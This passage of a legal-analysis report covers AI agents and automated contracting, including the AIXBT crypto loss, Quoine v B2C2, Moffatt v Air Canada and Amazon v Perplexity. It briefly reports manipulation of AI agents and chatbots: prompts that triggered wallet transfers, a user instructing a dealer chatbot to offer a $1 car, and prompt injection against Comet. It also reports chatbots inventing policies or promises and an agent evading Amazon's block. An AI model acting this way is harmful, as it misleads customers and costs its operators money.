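AIXBT, an agent that publishes commentary on crypto markets, lost about 55 ETH, worth roughly $100,000, on March 18, 2025. As in the Grok case, the transfer followed malicious prompts, but AIXBT's operator, known as 0rxbt, said that an intruder had gained access to the dashboard the team used to control the bot, and denied that anyone had manipulated the agent itself. OECD's *AI Crypto Bot AIXBT Hacked* (2025) also describes unauthorised access to the dashboard, followed by prompts that triggered the transfer. The team took the dashboard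 offline and moved its keys.

If the operator is right, this incident was more like a password theft than a case of an agent being confused. The instructions arrived through the channel the owners used, and the model could not detect that somebody else was typing. The same break-in would have worked against a conventional trading algorithm with a control panel, and the remedy is ordinary login security. Better logins would not have protected Grok's wallet, because the attacker in that case did not need to log in as anyone else.

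The operator had a reason to prefer this version. The price of AIXBT's token fell after the theft, and investors will probably forgive a weak login sooner than an agent that strangers can persuade to send them money. The Block's *AI crypto bot AIXBT lost $100,000 worth of ETH* (2025) reported only that the loss appeared to be either a scam or an exploit.

### No reversal, no supervised intermediary and no formal finding

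A bank that sends money to the wrong person can sometimes correct the entry or recall the payment, because it keeps the ledger itself. On a blockchain, many independent computers hold copies of the ledger, and they accept a transfer if the right key has signed it, whether or not the owner intended it. Once a transfer is confirmed, the normal way to undo it is for the recipient to send the funds back. Trust Wallet tells its customers that it cannot undo, freeze or refund a confirmed transaction, even when a thief made it.

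The person who received Lobstar Wilde's tokens did not want to return any of them and sold them for cash within 15 minutes. Most of Grok's money was recovered, but only because the attacker agreed to return it.

No routine procedure exists for reversing a blockchain transfer, but intervention can be technically possible. In April 2026 an attacker took about 116,500 rsETH, a token backed by ETH, from the crypto project Kelp DAO. Two days later the Security Council of Arbitrum, a group with emergency powers over that network, froze stolen ETH that had reached an Arbitrum address. Unlock Blockchain reported that holders of Arbitrum's own token then voted to release about $70 million for the victims, with 91% of the voting power in favour.

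The Arbitrum freeze offers little reassurance to someone whose agent has just given away $40,000. It required a body with the power to act, a sum large enough to make it act, and a thief who left the money within its reach for long enough. There is often very little time to intervene. Travers Smith's *DeFi exploits, on-chain interventions, and the private key*, a law firm's survey of crypto recovery, describes attackers who drained about $285 million from the Drift Protocol, an exchange on Solana, in twelve minutes. When transfers are this fast and final, checking an agent's transfer before it goes out is much more useful than checking it afterwards.

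For American shares, the market access rule requires a registered broker to make that check. Nothing similar stood between Lobstar Wilde and the Solana network, so the only limits on the agent were the ones Pash chose to set. Bankr did stand between Grok and the blockchain, and it was well placed to refuse the transfer. But it chose its own safeguards and, unlike Knight, had no duty to review them every year. Such a review might have caught the missing block on Grok, though Knight's own review missed the faults in its controls.

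No regulator or court has published an account of any of these losses like the SEC's account of Knight's. The blockchain shows to the second when the tokens moved and where they went, but not why. The explanation is in Pash's session logs, in Bankr's and xAI's records, and in a post that the attacker deleted before CryptoSlate could examine it. Researchers can test other models on the same decision, as Wang and colleagues have done, but they can't recover those records. The operator's statement is still the only evidence of whether the AIXBT agent was manipulated.

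## Quoine v B2C2, 2017–2020: are contracts made between two programs binding?

A crypto exchange keeps its own ledger of what each customer holds, so it can undo a trade, which a blockchain can't. On April 20, 2017, the Singapore exchange Quoine undid trades from the night before in which two of its customers had paid about 250 times the market price for ETH. The seller, a trading firm called B2C2, sued and won. No person had made or even seen these trades. B2C2's program had offered to sell, and Quoine's had accepted on the customers' behalf. The courts had to decide whether that produced a binding contract, and whether such an obvious mistake could invalidate it.

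### How one ETH came to cost 10 bitcoins

Quoine ran the exchange and did about 98% of the market making on it, using a program that copied prices from other exchanges and posted orders based on them. On April 13 Quoine changed the passwords on several critical systems but forgot to update this program, which lost its price feed and stopped posting new orders to trade ETH for bitcoin. The alert for such failures was off, according to the Singapore Court of Appeal's *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020). Over the next six days, trades used up nearly all the old orders.

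Quoine lent ETH to some customers. To check that they could repay, its system constantly calculated what it would cost to buy the ETH back from the sellers then on the exchange. Suppose a customer owes 100 ETH. At the normal price of 0.04 bitcoins each, the debt is 4 bitcoins. If the only sellers left want 1 bitcoin per ETH, the same debt becomes 100 bitcoins, and a customer who could easily repay looks insolvent. On the night of April 19, the system classed two borrowers as insolvent in this way, a firm called Pulsar and a trader named Yu Tomita. It then placed orders on their behalf to buy ETH at the best price available, however high.

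Those orders used up the cheaper offers and reached B2C2's. B2C2's program normally set its price from the 20 best orders on the exchange, and it would have stopped working if there were no orders to read. To prevent that, B2C2's co-founder Maxime Boonen had given it a fallback price of 10 bitcoins per ETH, and the program was now offering ETH at that price or slightly below.

B2C2 sold 309.2518 ETH for about 3,092.5 bitcoins. At 0.04 bitcoins each, the ETH was worth about 12.4 bitcoins (309.2518 × 0.04), so B2C2 gained roughly 3,080. Quoine later valued the claim at $3.71 million, or about $1,200 per bitcoin, while B2C2 valued it at $4.19 million including interest. Both valuations come from the Singapore International Commercial Court's ruling on costs and interim payments, *B2C2 Ltd v Quoine Pte Ltd* (2019). Quoine's system had spent about 3,000 bitcoins on Pulsar's behalf, though Pulsar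 had only about 13.5, because Quoine had not built in a check that the customer could pay.

B2C2's program limited the size of its sales, but the limit did not take the sale price into account. According to the same court's main judgment, also called *B2C2 Ltd v Quoine Pte Ltd* (2019), the program multiplied the amount of ETH by B2C2's own benchmark price, then $50 per ETH. By that measure, all 309 ETH came to about $15,500, even though they sold for bitcoin worth several million dollars. Boonen had built the limit to protect B2C2 from selling too much ETH. A limit on what B2C2 could receive would have protected only the people it traded with. Crypto markets were then unregulated, so no equivalent of the American market access rule required B2C2 to check the price.

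### The cancelled trades and the $4 million

At 6:15 the next morning, Boonen emailed Quoine's support team with the subject line "Major Quoine database breakdown, please call us urgently". Quoine's chief technology officer, with strong encouragement from Pulsar, cancelled the trades and took the bitcoins back from B2C2's account.

Quoine's own terms made cancelling the trades hard to defend, because they stated that once the exchange had filled an order, "such an action is irreversible". Quoine relied on a risk notice, posted on its website four weeks before the trades, that let it cancel a transaction at an "aberrant value". Both courts held that the notice was not part of the contract, because Quoine had not done enough to bring it to customers' attention. A clear cancellation clause that customers had properly accepted might well have ended the dispute.

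The trial judge, Simon Thorley, found that Quoine had breached its contract with B2C2 and had also committed a breach of trust. The Court of Appeal agreed about the contract but rejected the finding of breach of trust. Thorley awarded damages instead of making Quoine hand over the bitcoins, since their price had risen so much that handing them over would have caused Quoine substantial hardship. In September 2019 he ordered Quoine to pay $4 million into court while its appeal was pending. Quoine couldn't afford this alone, but its directors and its Japanese parent company had agreed to cover it.

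The judge left the final sum to a later hearing, which would also consider a clause in Quoine's terms that limited its liability to what the customer had paid for its services. If that clause held, B2C2 would receive very little despite winning the case. But the rulings put the loss on Quoine, whose oversight had led to the dispute, rather than on the two customers, who had never had 3,000 bitcoins.

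### When a mistake cancels a contract

Quoine's main defence was unilateral mistake. People are normally bound by what they appear to agree to, whatever they privately believe. The doctrine makes an exception when one party is mistaken and the other knows or should know it.

Singapore law has two versions of the rule on unilateral mistake. Under the common law, the mistake must concern a fundamental term of the contract, such as the price, and the other party must actually have known about it. The contract is then void, meaning it never existed. The second version comes from equity, a separate body of rules that judges developed to soften harsh results. Under this version, the other party need not have known about the mistake if a reasonable person would have noticed it, but they must have behaved unconscionably. The contract is then voidable, meaning it stands until the mistaken party has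 it set aside. A court can refuse to set it aside if doing so would hurt an innocent third party.

The rule covers only mistakes about a contract's terms, so it excludes many others. In *Smith v Hughes*, an English case from 1871, a racehorse trainer bought new oats from a farmer, believing they were old. The judges held that the trainer could not escape the contract merely because he was wrong about the oats' age, even if the farmer had noticed the mistake and kept quiet. To escape it, he had to have believed the farmer was *promising* old oats, and the farmer had to have known he believed it.

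Four of the five appeal judges applied these rules to Quoine in three steps. They first held that the programs had made contracts. The parties had chosen to trade through programs without knowing what the terms would be, much as a driver and a car park operator make a contract through a ticket machine. One program's offer and the other's acceptance were therefore enough.

Next, they held that nobody had been mistaken about a term. Both programs had worked as their programmers designed them to, and the price was the one the programs had produced. Pulsar and Tomita had wrongly believed that Quoine's exchange wouldn't break down, which resembles the trainer's belief about the oats. Because that mistake wasn't about a term, the common-law defence failed.

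The judges still considered what B2C2 had known, in case the equitable version was wider. A program doesn't know anything, and everyone at B2C2 learned of the trades only afterwards, so the judges looked at the programmer, Boonen. B2C2's program was deterministic, meaning that it always produced the same output from the same input, so its behaviour could be traced back to his decisions. The test was whether he had known, or should have known, that only a mistaken party would ever accept the offer, and had acted to take advantage of this.

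The majority counted knowledge acquired at any time from the writing of the program until the contract was made. Otherwise a trader could discover that another firm's system had failed, leave its own program running and collect the profits. The majority also counted the knowledge of whoever was running the program, even if someone else had written it.

### What Boonen was thinking

Quoine argued that the fallback price was a trap. Boonen had first set it close to infinity, later lowered it to the equivalent of about 50 bitcoins per ETH, and in June 2016 lowered it again to 10. Quoine's expert thought this suspicious because the exchange was less likely to reject an order at 10. B2C2 had also changed its code on April 13, 2017, the day Quoine's price feed failed.

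Boonen admitted that he wanted the exchange to accept the orders, but he also had more ordinary reasons for the change. The old figure had applied to every pair of currencies that B2C2 traded, and by 2016 these included bitcoin and the volatile South African rand, so he set a separate price for each pair. He also thought that 50 was too high to be a useful safeguard. B2C2's expert persuaded the judge that the change on April 13 was routine.

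Thorley believed Boonen. He found that Boonen had chosen a price so favourable that B2C2 "would not regret it" if someone accepted, and had hoped to profit if that ever happened. But Boonen thought it unlikely and hadn't considered in any detail how it might happen. The majority on appeal let these findings stand, and added that someone whose plan had just worked was unlikely to have written the alarmed email.

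### Lord Mance's dissent

The fifth judge, Lord Mance, had previously sat on the UK Supreme Court. He agreed that the programs could make contracts and that nobody had been mistaken about a term, but he would have let Quoine cancel the trades in equity. He thought the court should ask what any reasonable trader would have thought on learning of the trades and the state of the market, and that the only possible answer was that something had gone badly wrong. B2C2 had said so itself in an email that the trial judge didn't mention in the decision.

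Mance, who wrote that "computers are outworkers, not overlords," objected that the majority's test left out the facts that usually matter most in a case of mistake. When two people negotiate, a court asks what each of them knew about the market at the time. Here the majority asked whether Boonen had believed, a year earlier, that *every* possible trade at 10 bitcoins would be a mistake. Hardly anyone could believe that about a price meant for events they can't foresee.

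The majority thought it artificial to imagine a trader looking at the deal just before it closed. The parties had chosen a way of trading that did not allow a final check, and they could have negotiated a right to review trades but didn't.

Mance's solution is harder to apply when a party has already resold what it received. Before Quoine reversed the trades, B2C2's program had sold slightly under a third of the bitcoins on nine other exchanges. The reversal therefore left B2C2 with about 1,000 bitcoins to replace, and if the price had jumped before it did so, it would have lost money because of Quoine's error. B2C2 didn't rely on this in court, and Mance would have protected third parties and anyone who had suffered a real detriment. But programs resell within seconds, so a court that followed him would often face this problem.

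Mance has the better argument on these facts. The majority's test most favours a programmer who sets an extreme price without thinking much about when anyone would pay it. Its main advantage is certainty, since traders can rely on a completed trade and exchanges have a strong incentive to write a proper cancellation clause.

### Does the test work for a language model?

The majority's reasoning depends on the program being deterministic. The judges in the majority described B2C2's program as unable to develop its own responses to changing conditions, which isn't true of an AI agent. The trial judge expected the law to develop further for a computer that could be said to have "a mind of its own".

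Suppose a furniture maker's agent lists a $400 chair for $4, and an office manager's agent orders 500 of them. The furniture maker stands to lose $198,000. The buying agent has written in its log that the price is probably an error.

If the manager had had the same thought and placed the order, the contract would be void. With an agent, it is hard to say whose thoughts count. The model developer trained the model for millions of users and knows nothing about these chairs. The agent vendor wrote the loop and the tools. The manager, who deployed the agent, wrote "find us some decent chairs, as cheap as possible". None of them expected a mistaken offer or planned to exploit one, so on the majority's test the contract probably stands. A company could then keep windfalls that it would have to give up if its staff had placed the orders.

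Parts of the majority's test would still apply to some deployers. One who tells an agent to look for pricing errors has the necessary intention from the start. So does one who reads the log before the order goes out and lets it proceed. Courts also treat deliberately avoiding knowledge as actual knowledge. But the test would not cover the ordinary deployer, who never reads the log. A court could treat the remark in the log as the deployer's own knowledge, as it might with something an employee had noticed. That would be a considerable step, because what a model writes about its actions is unreliable evidence of why it took them.

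Under Mance's test, a court would ask what a reasonable buyer would think of a $400 chair priced at $4, which doesn't require a programmer or a log. The test would help less if the agent had listed the chair at $300, since that could just be a discount.

The furniture maker is also in a stronger position than Pulsar was. The majority found no mistake about the price because both programs had worked as intended, and Boonen had personally chosen the figure of 10. Nobody at the furniture maker chose $4, so its lawyers could argue that there was a mistake about a term. They would have to show that the agent had departed from its instructions, which may have been very loose.

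### What the statutes settle

In the United States, legislation has largely settled the easier question of whether two programs can make a contract at all. Every state except New York has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA) of 1999. Under section 14, two programs can form a contract even if no person knew what they were doing or reviewed the terms. UETA calls such programs "electronic agents". Its drafters had preset programs in mind, but noted in their commentary that software might one day act autonomously, and that courts could then read the definition to include it.

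Section 10 of UETA covers errors in two situations. In the first, the parties have agreed on a procedure for catching errors, such as confirming any order above 100 units. If one party follows it and the other doesn't, the party that complied can escape the consequences of any error the other would have caught by complying. In the second, a person makes an error while dealing with somebody else's program, for example by typing 1,000 instead of 10. That person can withdraw if the program offered no chance to prevent or correct the error, provided they report the error promptly, return what they received and haven't benefited from it.

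This second right belongs to individuals who make their own errors, so it wouldn't help the furniture maker, whose agent made the error. In other cases, section 10 refers the parties to their contract and the ordinary law of mistake. American law is more generous to the mistaken party than Singapore's. Under the *Restatement (Second) of Contracts*, an influential summary of American contract law, one party's mistake about a basic assumption can make a contract voidable if the other party had reason to know of the mistake, or if enforcing the contract would be unconscionable. A court would still have to decide whose reason to know counts when the other party is a program.

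The federal E-SIGN Act of 2000 is more limited. Under it, a court can't refuse to enforce a contract solely because electronic agents helped to make it, as long as the agents' actions are legally attributable to the person the contract would bind. The act doesn't specify when actions are attributable, and it has no rule on errors. Neither statute requires a business to deal with a customer's agent, which is the issue in Amazon v Perplexity.

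The UN's trade law commission, UNCITRAL, tried to fill some of these gaps with its Model Law on Automated Contracting, adopted in July 2024. The law expressly covers non-deterministic systems, and under Article 5 a contract made by one is as valid as any other contract. Article 7 deals with attribution, which means legally treating a system's action as the act of a person or company. The parties can agree on how to attribute actions. If they haven't, an action is attributed to whoever used the system for that purpose, even if the result was unexpected. UNCITRAL's (2025) guide to the model law lists factors that may matter, including who deployed the system, who controlled its settings and who benefited. These factors will usually point to the deployer, who may still have a claim against the vendor under other law. This approach also rules out treating the system itself as responsible, as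 Air Canada tried to do with its chatbot in Moffatt v Air Canada.

Attributing a program's actions to its deployer doesn't establish what the deployer knew. UNCITRAL's drafters considered a rule for deciding this based on the system's design and the circumstances in which it was deployed, but they dropped the rule and left the question to judges.

They did include an optional rule on unexpected actions, Article 8. A party can't rely on an action by the other party's system if the other party could not reasonably have expected that action and the first party knew, or should have known, that the other didn't expect it. This is broader than the Singapore majority's approach because it doesn't require a mistake about a term or unconscionable behaviour. The furniture maker would have a good chance of succeeding under it.

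Quoine's customers might have had one too, but the article doesn't settle their hardest problem, which is what B2C2 should have known. The guide explains that "should have known" refers to a reasonable person in the same situation as the party. B2C2 would keep its bitcoins if that person is a trader who is asleep while the program runs, but would lose if it is a trader who can see the price. The parties' agreement also overrides Article 8, so a seller could try to exclude it with a clause making all sales final.

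The model law has no force until a legislature enacts it. In December 2024, the UN General Assembly passed a resolution without a vote recommending that all states consider it (*Model Law on Automated Contracting*, 2024). More than a hundred jurisdictions have enacted UNCITRAL's earlier texts on electronic commerce, according to the UN Information Service (2024), but it is unclear whether any had enacted the model law by late 2026.

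In the meantime, businesses can write their own rules on errors into their contracts. *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions* (Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner, 2026) contains draft standard terms for this, though the European Law Institute had not approved them as of May.

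## Moffatt v Air Canada, 2024: a company held to what its chatbot said

Unlike the traders in the Quoine case, who had agreed to deal with each other through programs, a consumer more often deals with a single program on a company's website and takes what it writes as the company's word. In November 2022 Air Canada's chatbot told a customer, Jake Moffatt, that people flying because of a death in the family could travel first and claim a discount later. The airline's policy did not allow this. In February 2024 the Civil Resolution Tribunal, which decides small claims in British Columbia, ordered Air Canada to pay Moffatt 812.02 Canadian dollars.

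### Two answers on one website

Moffatt's grandmother died on November 11, and the same day Moffatt looked for a flight from Vancouver to Toronto. The Civil Resolution Tribunal's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) reproduces part of the chatbot's reply from Moffatt's screenshot. According to the reply, customers who "have already travelled" could apply for the reduced rate within 90 days of the ticket's issue, using a refund form. The words "bereavement fares" linked to another Air Canada page with the correct rule, which did not allow requests after the trip.

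Moffatt also phoned the airline, and an employee said the reduced fare would be about $380 each way. Nothing suggests that the employee said whether customers could apply for it afterwards. Moffatt bought two one-way tickets, for $794.98 and $845.38, and applied for the discount on November 17, the day before flying home. Air Canada refused. When Moffatt sent the screenshot the following February, an employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" but pointed to the link.

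Air Canada did not tell the tribunal how its chatbot worked. The conversation took place almost three weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so the chatbot may well have picked its reply from text that somebody at the airline had written. Canadian lawyer Barry Sookman's analysis, *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), describes the ruling as an incremental step from older law on pre-programmed tools, and if the chatbot was one of those tools, the step was very small.

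### The defence that made the case famous

Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its "agents, servants, or representatives", including a chatbot, but didn't explain why. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, took this to mean that the chatbot was in effect "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions", and called the argument remarkable. The phrase "separate legal entity" is Rivers's paraphrase, though commentators often attribute it to the airline, as Hinojosa does in *The Bot Gave Away the Store*. The airline's actual argument was, if anything, harder to defend, because taken literally it would also excuse a company when a human clerk gives a customer the wrong price, and companies are ordinarily liable for that.

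Rivers answered that a chatbot is "just a part of Air Canada's website", and that the airline is responsible for everything on its website, whether on a fixed page or in a chat. Rivers therefore only had to decide whether Air Canada had been careful enough, whereas the Singapore judges had to find a person whose knowledge they could treat as B2C2's.

### Negligent misrepresentation

Moffatt had no lawyer and didn't name a legal claim. Rivers treated the complaint as negligent misrepresentation, a civil wrong that doesn't depend on a contract. The claimant must show that:

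- the company owed them a duty of care;
- its statement was untrue, inaccurate or misleading;
- it made the statement negligently;
- they reasonably relied on it;
- relying on it caused them a loss.

Air Canada owed Moffatt a duty because it was selling a service to a consumer, and the airline had already admitted that the wording was misleading. On reliance, Rivers saw no reason why a customer should know that one part of the site was accurate and another wasn't. Rivers also accepted that Moffatt wouldn't have paid the full fare to fly at short notice.

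The finding of negligence has the least support. Rivers had no evidence of how Air Canada had built, tested or checked the chatbot. The decision relies on the airline's failure to explain why customers should trust the linked page more than the chatbot, or why they should have to check one page against another. These are good reasons to think Moffatt behaved sensibly, but they don't show what the airline did wrong. DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) suggests that courts may be moving towards strict liability in practice, where a company pays for a false statement however careful it was. The legal scholar Steve Hedley thought the tribunal had analysed the problem "only rather superficially" (Hedley (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*). That is fair, though Air Canada had given Rivers very little to analyse. A company that produced its test results and error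 rates might have a stronger defence.

Air Canada also relied on its tariff, which contains its contract terms, but didn't submit the relevant part. The case therefore doesn't establish whether a well-drafted disclaimer would protect a company. Quoine's risk notice failed because the exchange hadn't brought it to customers' attention, and a disclaimer that few chatbot users see could fail for the same reason.

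Rivers set the damages at $650.88, the difference between what Moffatt paid and what two $380 fares would have cost with taxes and charges. Interest and tribunal fees made up the rest of the award. The decision seems to contain two $10 addition errors, both in the airline's favour, as the ticket prices it lists give a difference of $670.88.

The decision carries little formal weight as a precedent. Business Law Today points out that it isn't a court decision and that no court has to follow it. Rivers decided the case on documents, without an oral hearing, and an employee rather than an outside lawyer represented the airline.

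### A false statement is not a broken promise

The tribunal held Air Canada liable for negligent misrepresentation, not for breaking a contract made by its chatbot. Damages for breach of contract normally aim to put the customer where they would have been if the company had kept its promise, while damages for negligent misrepresentation aim to put them where they would have been if nobody had misled them. Both approaches would have given Moffatt about the same sum, because a customer who knew the rule could have asked for the reduced fare before flying.

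The sum a company owes can differ greatly depending on whether its chatbot made a binding promise or only misinformed the customer. KSL's *What is a company's obligation when AI chatbot makes a promise* describes the case of Robert Brown, a Utah homeowner whose home warranty company agreed through its chatbot to pay $3,000 towards a new air conditioner. The company then backed out and blamed the chatbot's programming. The company owes Brown $3,000 if the chatbot made a binding promise, but if it only misinformed him, he can claim what he lost by believing it. That might be most of the price of a new unit if he bought one instead of repairing the old one, or nothing if he hadn't yet bought anything. The state's consumer protection office told KSL that the company is ultimately responsible for its chatbot, but that doesn't settle which sum it owes.

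Hinojosa would hold companies to such promises under the doctrine of apparent authority. An agent (in the legal sense of someone who acts for another) can bind a company without permission if the company's own conduct led a reasonable customer to think the agent had permission. A company that uses a chatbot under its own logo to handle claims has arguably done that. Schneier on Security's *If an AI Chatbot Misleads You, Who Is to Blame?* (2026) argues similarly that a company is bound by contracts its human agents sign and should not escape that obligation by using software instead.

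Agency law is hard to apply to chatbots because it developed for people and companies, which can owe duties of their own. Hinojosa thinks courts can apply it without treating chatbots as legal persons. The statutes on automated contracting attribute a program's acts directly to its user, so they don't rely on agency law.

### A car for $1 and an invented login policy

In 2023 a Chevrolet dealer in Watsonville, California, had a customer-service chatbot that ran on ChatGPT. After a software engineer got it to write code, other people started playing with it. According to the AI Incident Database, one of them, Chris Bakke, told it to agree with anything the customer said and to end each reply by saying it was a "legally binding offer". The chatbot then agreed to sell a new Chevrolet Tahoe for $1.

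No sale followed, and no court considered the matter. Business Insider's *A car dealership added an AI chatbot to its site* (2023) gave the reporter's own view that the deal was not legally binding. Fullpath, which supplied the chatbot, switched it off on the dealer's site. Fullpath's chief executive said visitors had spent hours trying to make the chatbot misbehave, and Business Insider confirmed from some of the logs that the chatbot often refused.

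The reporter was almost certainly right. A court deciding whether a message is an offer asks how a reasonable person in the recipient's position would understand it. Bakke had dictated the chatbot's words, so he could hardly take them for the dealer's decision to give away a car. Apparent authority also fails, because nothing the dealer did suggested that its chatbot could sell cars for $1. Even if there had been a contract, the rule on unilateral mistake would probably have cancelled it, because Bakke knew the dealer didn't intend to make that deal.

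Hinojosa describes a less clear-cut case. A customer of a small British shop reportedly spent an hour persuading its chatbot to offer a discount, which grew to 80%, and then ordered goods worth thousands of pounds. The ordering system rejected the chatbot's coupon code, so the customer paid a deposit and typed the code into the comments. The owner cancelled the order and refunded the deposit. The account comes from an anonymous Reddit post. If it is accurate, the hour of haggling and the rejected code suggest that the customer knew something was wrong. A customer who had received the same code in reply to a simple question during a clearance sale would have a much stronger claim to the discount.

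In April 2025 Cursor, a coding tool made by Anysphere, began logging users out when they switched between computers. One of them wrote to customer support, and an AI system named "Sam" replied by email that Cursor worked with "one device per subscription as a core security feature" (quoted in eWeek). The answer was believable, but Anysphere had no such policy. According to Goldman (2025), in *A customer support AI went rogue*, users then reported cancelling their subscriptions, though nobody has published a count.

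Anysphere's co-founder Michael Truell apologised and refunded the developer who had reported the problem. Slashdot's *Cursor AI's Own Support Bot Hallucinated Its Usage Policy* adds that the company began labelling AI replies and traced the logouts to a software bug that appeared on slow connections. Anysphere seems to have borne most of the harm, through lost subscriptions and embarrassment.

No customer would want to enforce that policy, but some could have lost money by believing it. A programmer with two computers who had bought a second subscription after reading Sam's email would have a claim very like Moffatt's. Relying on the email would have been reasonable, because it came through the official channel and answered an ordinary question, and many software companies do limit the number of devices. The programmer could also show a loss, whereas Bakke could have shown neither reasonable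 reliance nor a loss.

### Courts and regulators since Moffatt

DLA Piper knew of no similar decision in the United States as of June 2026, though California has passed a statute that bars companies from blaming an AI system's autonomy. The fullest ruling comes from Germany, where a chatbot for Aesthetify, a beauty clinic company, described the company's two managing directors as medical specialists. Both are doctors, but neither had the specialist training, and two of the three titles the chatbot gave them don't exist. After each answer, the chatbot offered to book an appointment. A consumer association sued, and on May 12, 2026, the Higher Regional Court of Hamm prohibited the claims. Each breach can be fined up to €250,000.

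Aesthetify explicitly made the argument that Rivers had inferred from Air Canada's defence. According to the judgment, which the claimant Verbraucherzentrale NRW published, the company argued that the chatbot worked autonomously from statistical probabilities, so no human decision lay behind its answers. It added that an outside firm had built the chatbot using only texts from Aesthetify, which did not contain the false titles.

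The judges held that the chatbot was a technical tool and that its answers were Aesthetify's own conduct. They inferred that the company controlled the chatbot because, after the complaint, it had easily added an instruction to answer neutrally and a filter that blocked the German word for a medical specialist. A company that couldn't correct its chatbot would have an even weaker excuse for leaving it running, though it may seem harsh to use a quick fix against the company that made it.

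Aesthetify also argued that consumers know chatbots make mistakes. The judges thought that many people trust a computer's answer more than a human's, and that Aesthetify was unlikely to have installed a chatbot its customers distrusted. They didn't decide whether a company is responsible for a false answer that a user provokes with a leading question, so the ruling wouldn't have helped Bakke. Because the association wanted an injunction, it didn't have to prove that any patient had relied on the answers or lost money. The court permitted an appeal, and CMS's *Verbraucherzentrale Nordrhein-Westfalen e.V. v. Aesthetify GmbH* (2026) lists the ruling as not final as of June.

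In China, the Hangzhou Internet Court decided for the company, on different facts. In June 2025, a user asked a general-purpose chatbot about a university. The chatbot gave the wrong location for a campus, insisted that it was right and promised the user 100,000 yuan (about $14,000) if it wasn't. The user sued for 9,999 yuan, according to Li's *AI Chatbot Promised User US$14,000, Court Says It Doesn't Have to Pay* (2026). Liang reports in *Hangzhou AI hallucination case* that the court held that the promise didn't express the provider's intention and that an AI system cannot act as anyone's agent or representative. The provider would be liable only if it had been at fault, which a wrong answer alone doesn't prove.

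The result in the Chinese case is easy to reconcile with Moffatt, because Air Canada's chatbot was answering questions about the airline's own fares, while the Chinese chatbot was a general-purpose service that ended up offering a bet. The reasoning is harder to reconcile, because if an AI system can never represent a company, a shop could also disown its chatbot's promises.

By contrast, China has had a standard for AI customer service since September 1, 2026, under which businesses can't refuse to honour a promise on the ground that AI answers don't represent them, according to Wu Yansong, who helped draft it (人民日报客户端, *被AI客服“答非所问”折磨？*, 2026). The standard is voluntary. It might have helped a delivery rider described in the article, whom a platform had fined 50 yuan. The platform's AI system agreed to refund the fine, but a human representative then told him that AI replies were for reference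 only.

Britain's Competition and Markets Authority, which enforces consumer law, says in *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026) that a business is responsible for an AI agent in the same way as for an employee, even if another company designed or supplied it. The guidance covers agents that process refunds as well as those that answer questions. Businesses that break consumer law risk fines of up to 10% of their worldwide turnover and may have to compensate customers.

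Air Canada's chatbot could only give information, so the airline still had the money and Moffatt had to go to a tribunal to get it. An agent with the power to issue refunds might have paid Moffatt, and the airline would then have had to decide whether to pursue a grieving customer for $650. The Chinese article describes a man selling a sound card for 1,000 yuan who let a second-hand platform's AI system handle the sale. The system accepted 400 yuan when a buyer haggled. The man noticed the price only after the buyer had placed the order, and he cancelled it.

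## Amazon v Perplexity, 2025–2026: whose permission does a buying agent need?

In November 2025 Amazon sued Perplexity, an AI company whose Comet browser includes an agent that shops inside people's Amazon accounts. Unlike Air Canada, which put a chatbot on its own website, Amazon had not agreed to the agent's use, although the customers had. In March 2026 a federal judge in California ordered Perplexity to keep the agent out of those accounts. An appeal court cancelled the order in August because it held that the customer, not Perplexity, was entering Amazon's computers. Both rulings concerned a temporary order, so the case is still undecided. Neither court found that any buyer had lost money.

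### How Comet shops on Amazon

Comet runs on the user's own computer and displays web pages much as Google Chrome does. It has an optional agent called the Assistant, which a user might ask to buy a toaster on Amazon for under $100. Judge Milan Smith explains in the appeal court's opinion, *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc* (2026), that the Assistant takes a screenshot of the page in the browser and sends it to Perplexity's servers. The servers send back an instruction for the next step, such as opening a product page. The browser requests that page from Amazon, and the Assistant takes another screenshot. Perplexity's servers work out the steps, but only the user's browser exchanges data with Amazon.

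Amazon's computers can't easily tell Comet's agent from a person shopping. A browser normally identifies itself to a website with a line of text called a user-agent string, and Amazon wanted Comet's string to show when the agent was active. Amazon's terms require agents to identify themselves and stay on the public parts of the site, according to Cooley's *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law* (2026). Comet's agent worked inside password-protected accounts, where customers keep their addresses and payment details. In a passage quoted by Educated Guesswork, Amazon's complaint alleges that Perplexity disguised the agent's activity as coming from Chrome.

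### A year of warnings

Amazon's lawyer, Moez Kaba, gives the company's version of events in *Demand to Cease and Desist* (2025), a letter to Perplexity's chief executive. In November 2024, Perplexity's "Buy with Pro" feature placed customers' orders through a few Amazon accounts that Perplexity managed. Customers risked trouble with returns because the orders weren't in their own accounts. Perplexity agreed to stop, and to keep its agents out of Amazon's store until the two companies had agreed on terms.

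Amazon noticed Comet's agent in August 2025 and asked Perplexity to identify it. Perplexity refused, so Amazon blocked the agent. According to Kaba, within 24 hours Perplexity had released a new version of Comet that got past the block. The companies still dispute whether Perplexity knowingly changed the user-agent string to do this.

Kaba complained of harm to customers as well as to Amazon. The agent might miss the best price or delivery option, and it didn't offer to add a purchase to a delivery already on its way. Security researchers had also reported that attackers could use prompt injection to make Comet's agent steal data. Amazon staff had spent time tracing and blocking the agent, then had to start again. In its complaint, Amazon added a problem that has more to do with its business model. Advertisers on Amazon pay only for views by people, so the company would have to detect agents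 and exclude their views from the bill, as RetailWire reported.

Perplexity replied in a blog post that an agent "has exactly the same permissions you have" and acts only at the user's request (quoted in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Amazon Threatens Perplexity to Back Off from Its Shopping Site*). It compared the agent to an employee or hired assistant. It also called Amazon's letter a "bully tactic" and accused Amazon of putting adverts and upselling ahead of its customers, according to Semafor's *Perplexity cries ‘bully’ over Amazon’s legal threats* (2025).

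Perplexity is probably right about Amazon's motives, at least in part, since Amazon sells advertising to people who browse and has its own shopping agents. But the comparison with a hired assistant only partly supports Perplexity's case. A customer can send an assistant to a shop, but the shop doesn't have to let the assistant in, and an assistant who has been turned away can't fairly come back in disguise.

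### Why the customer's consent was not enough in March

Amazon sued under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main American law against hacking, and under a similar Californian law. Under the CFAA, a company can sue anyone who intentionally accesses its computers without authorisation and obtains information, if this causes losses of at least $5,000 within a year.

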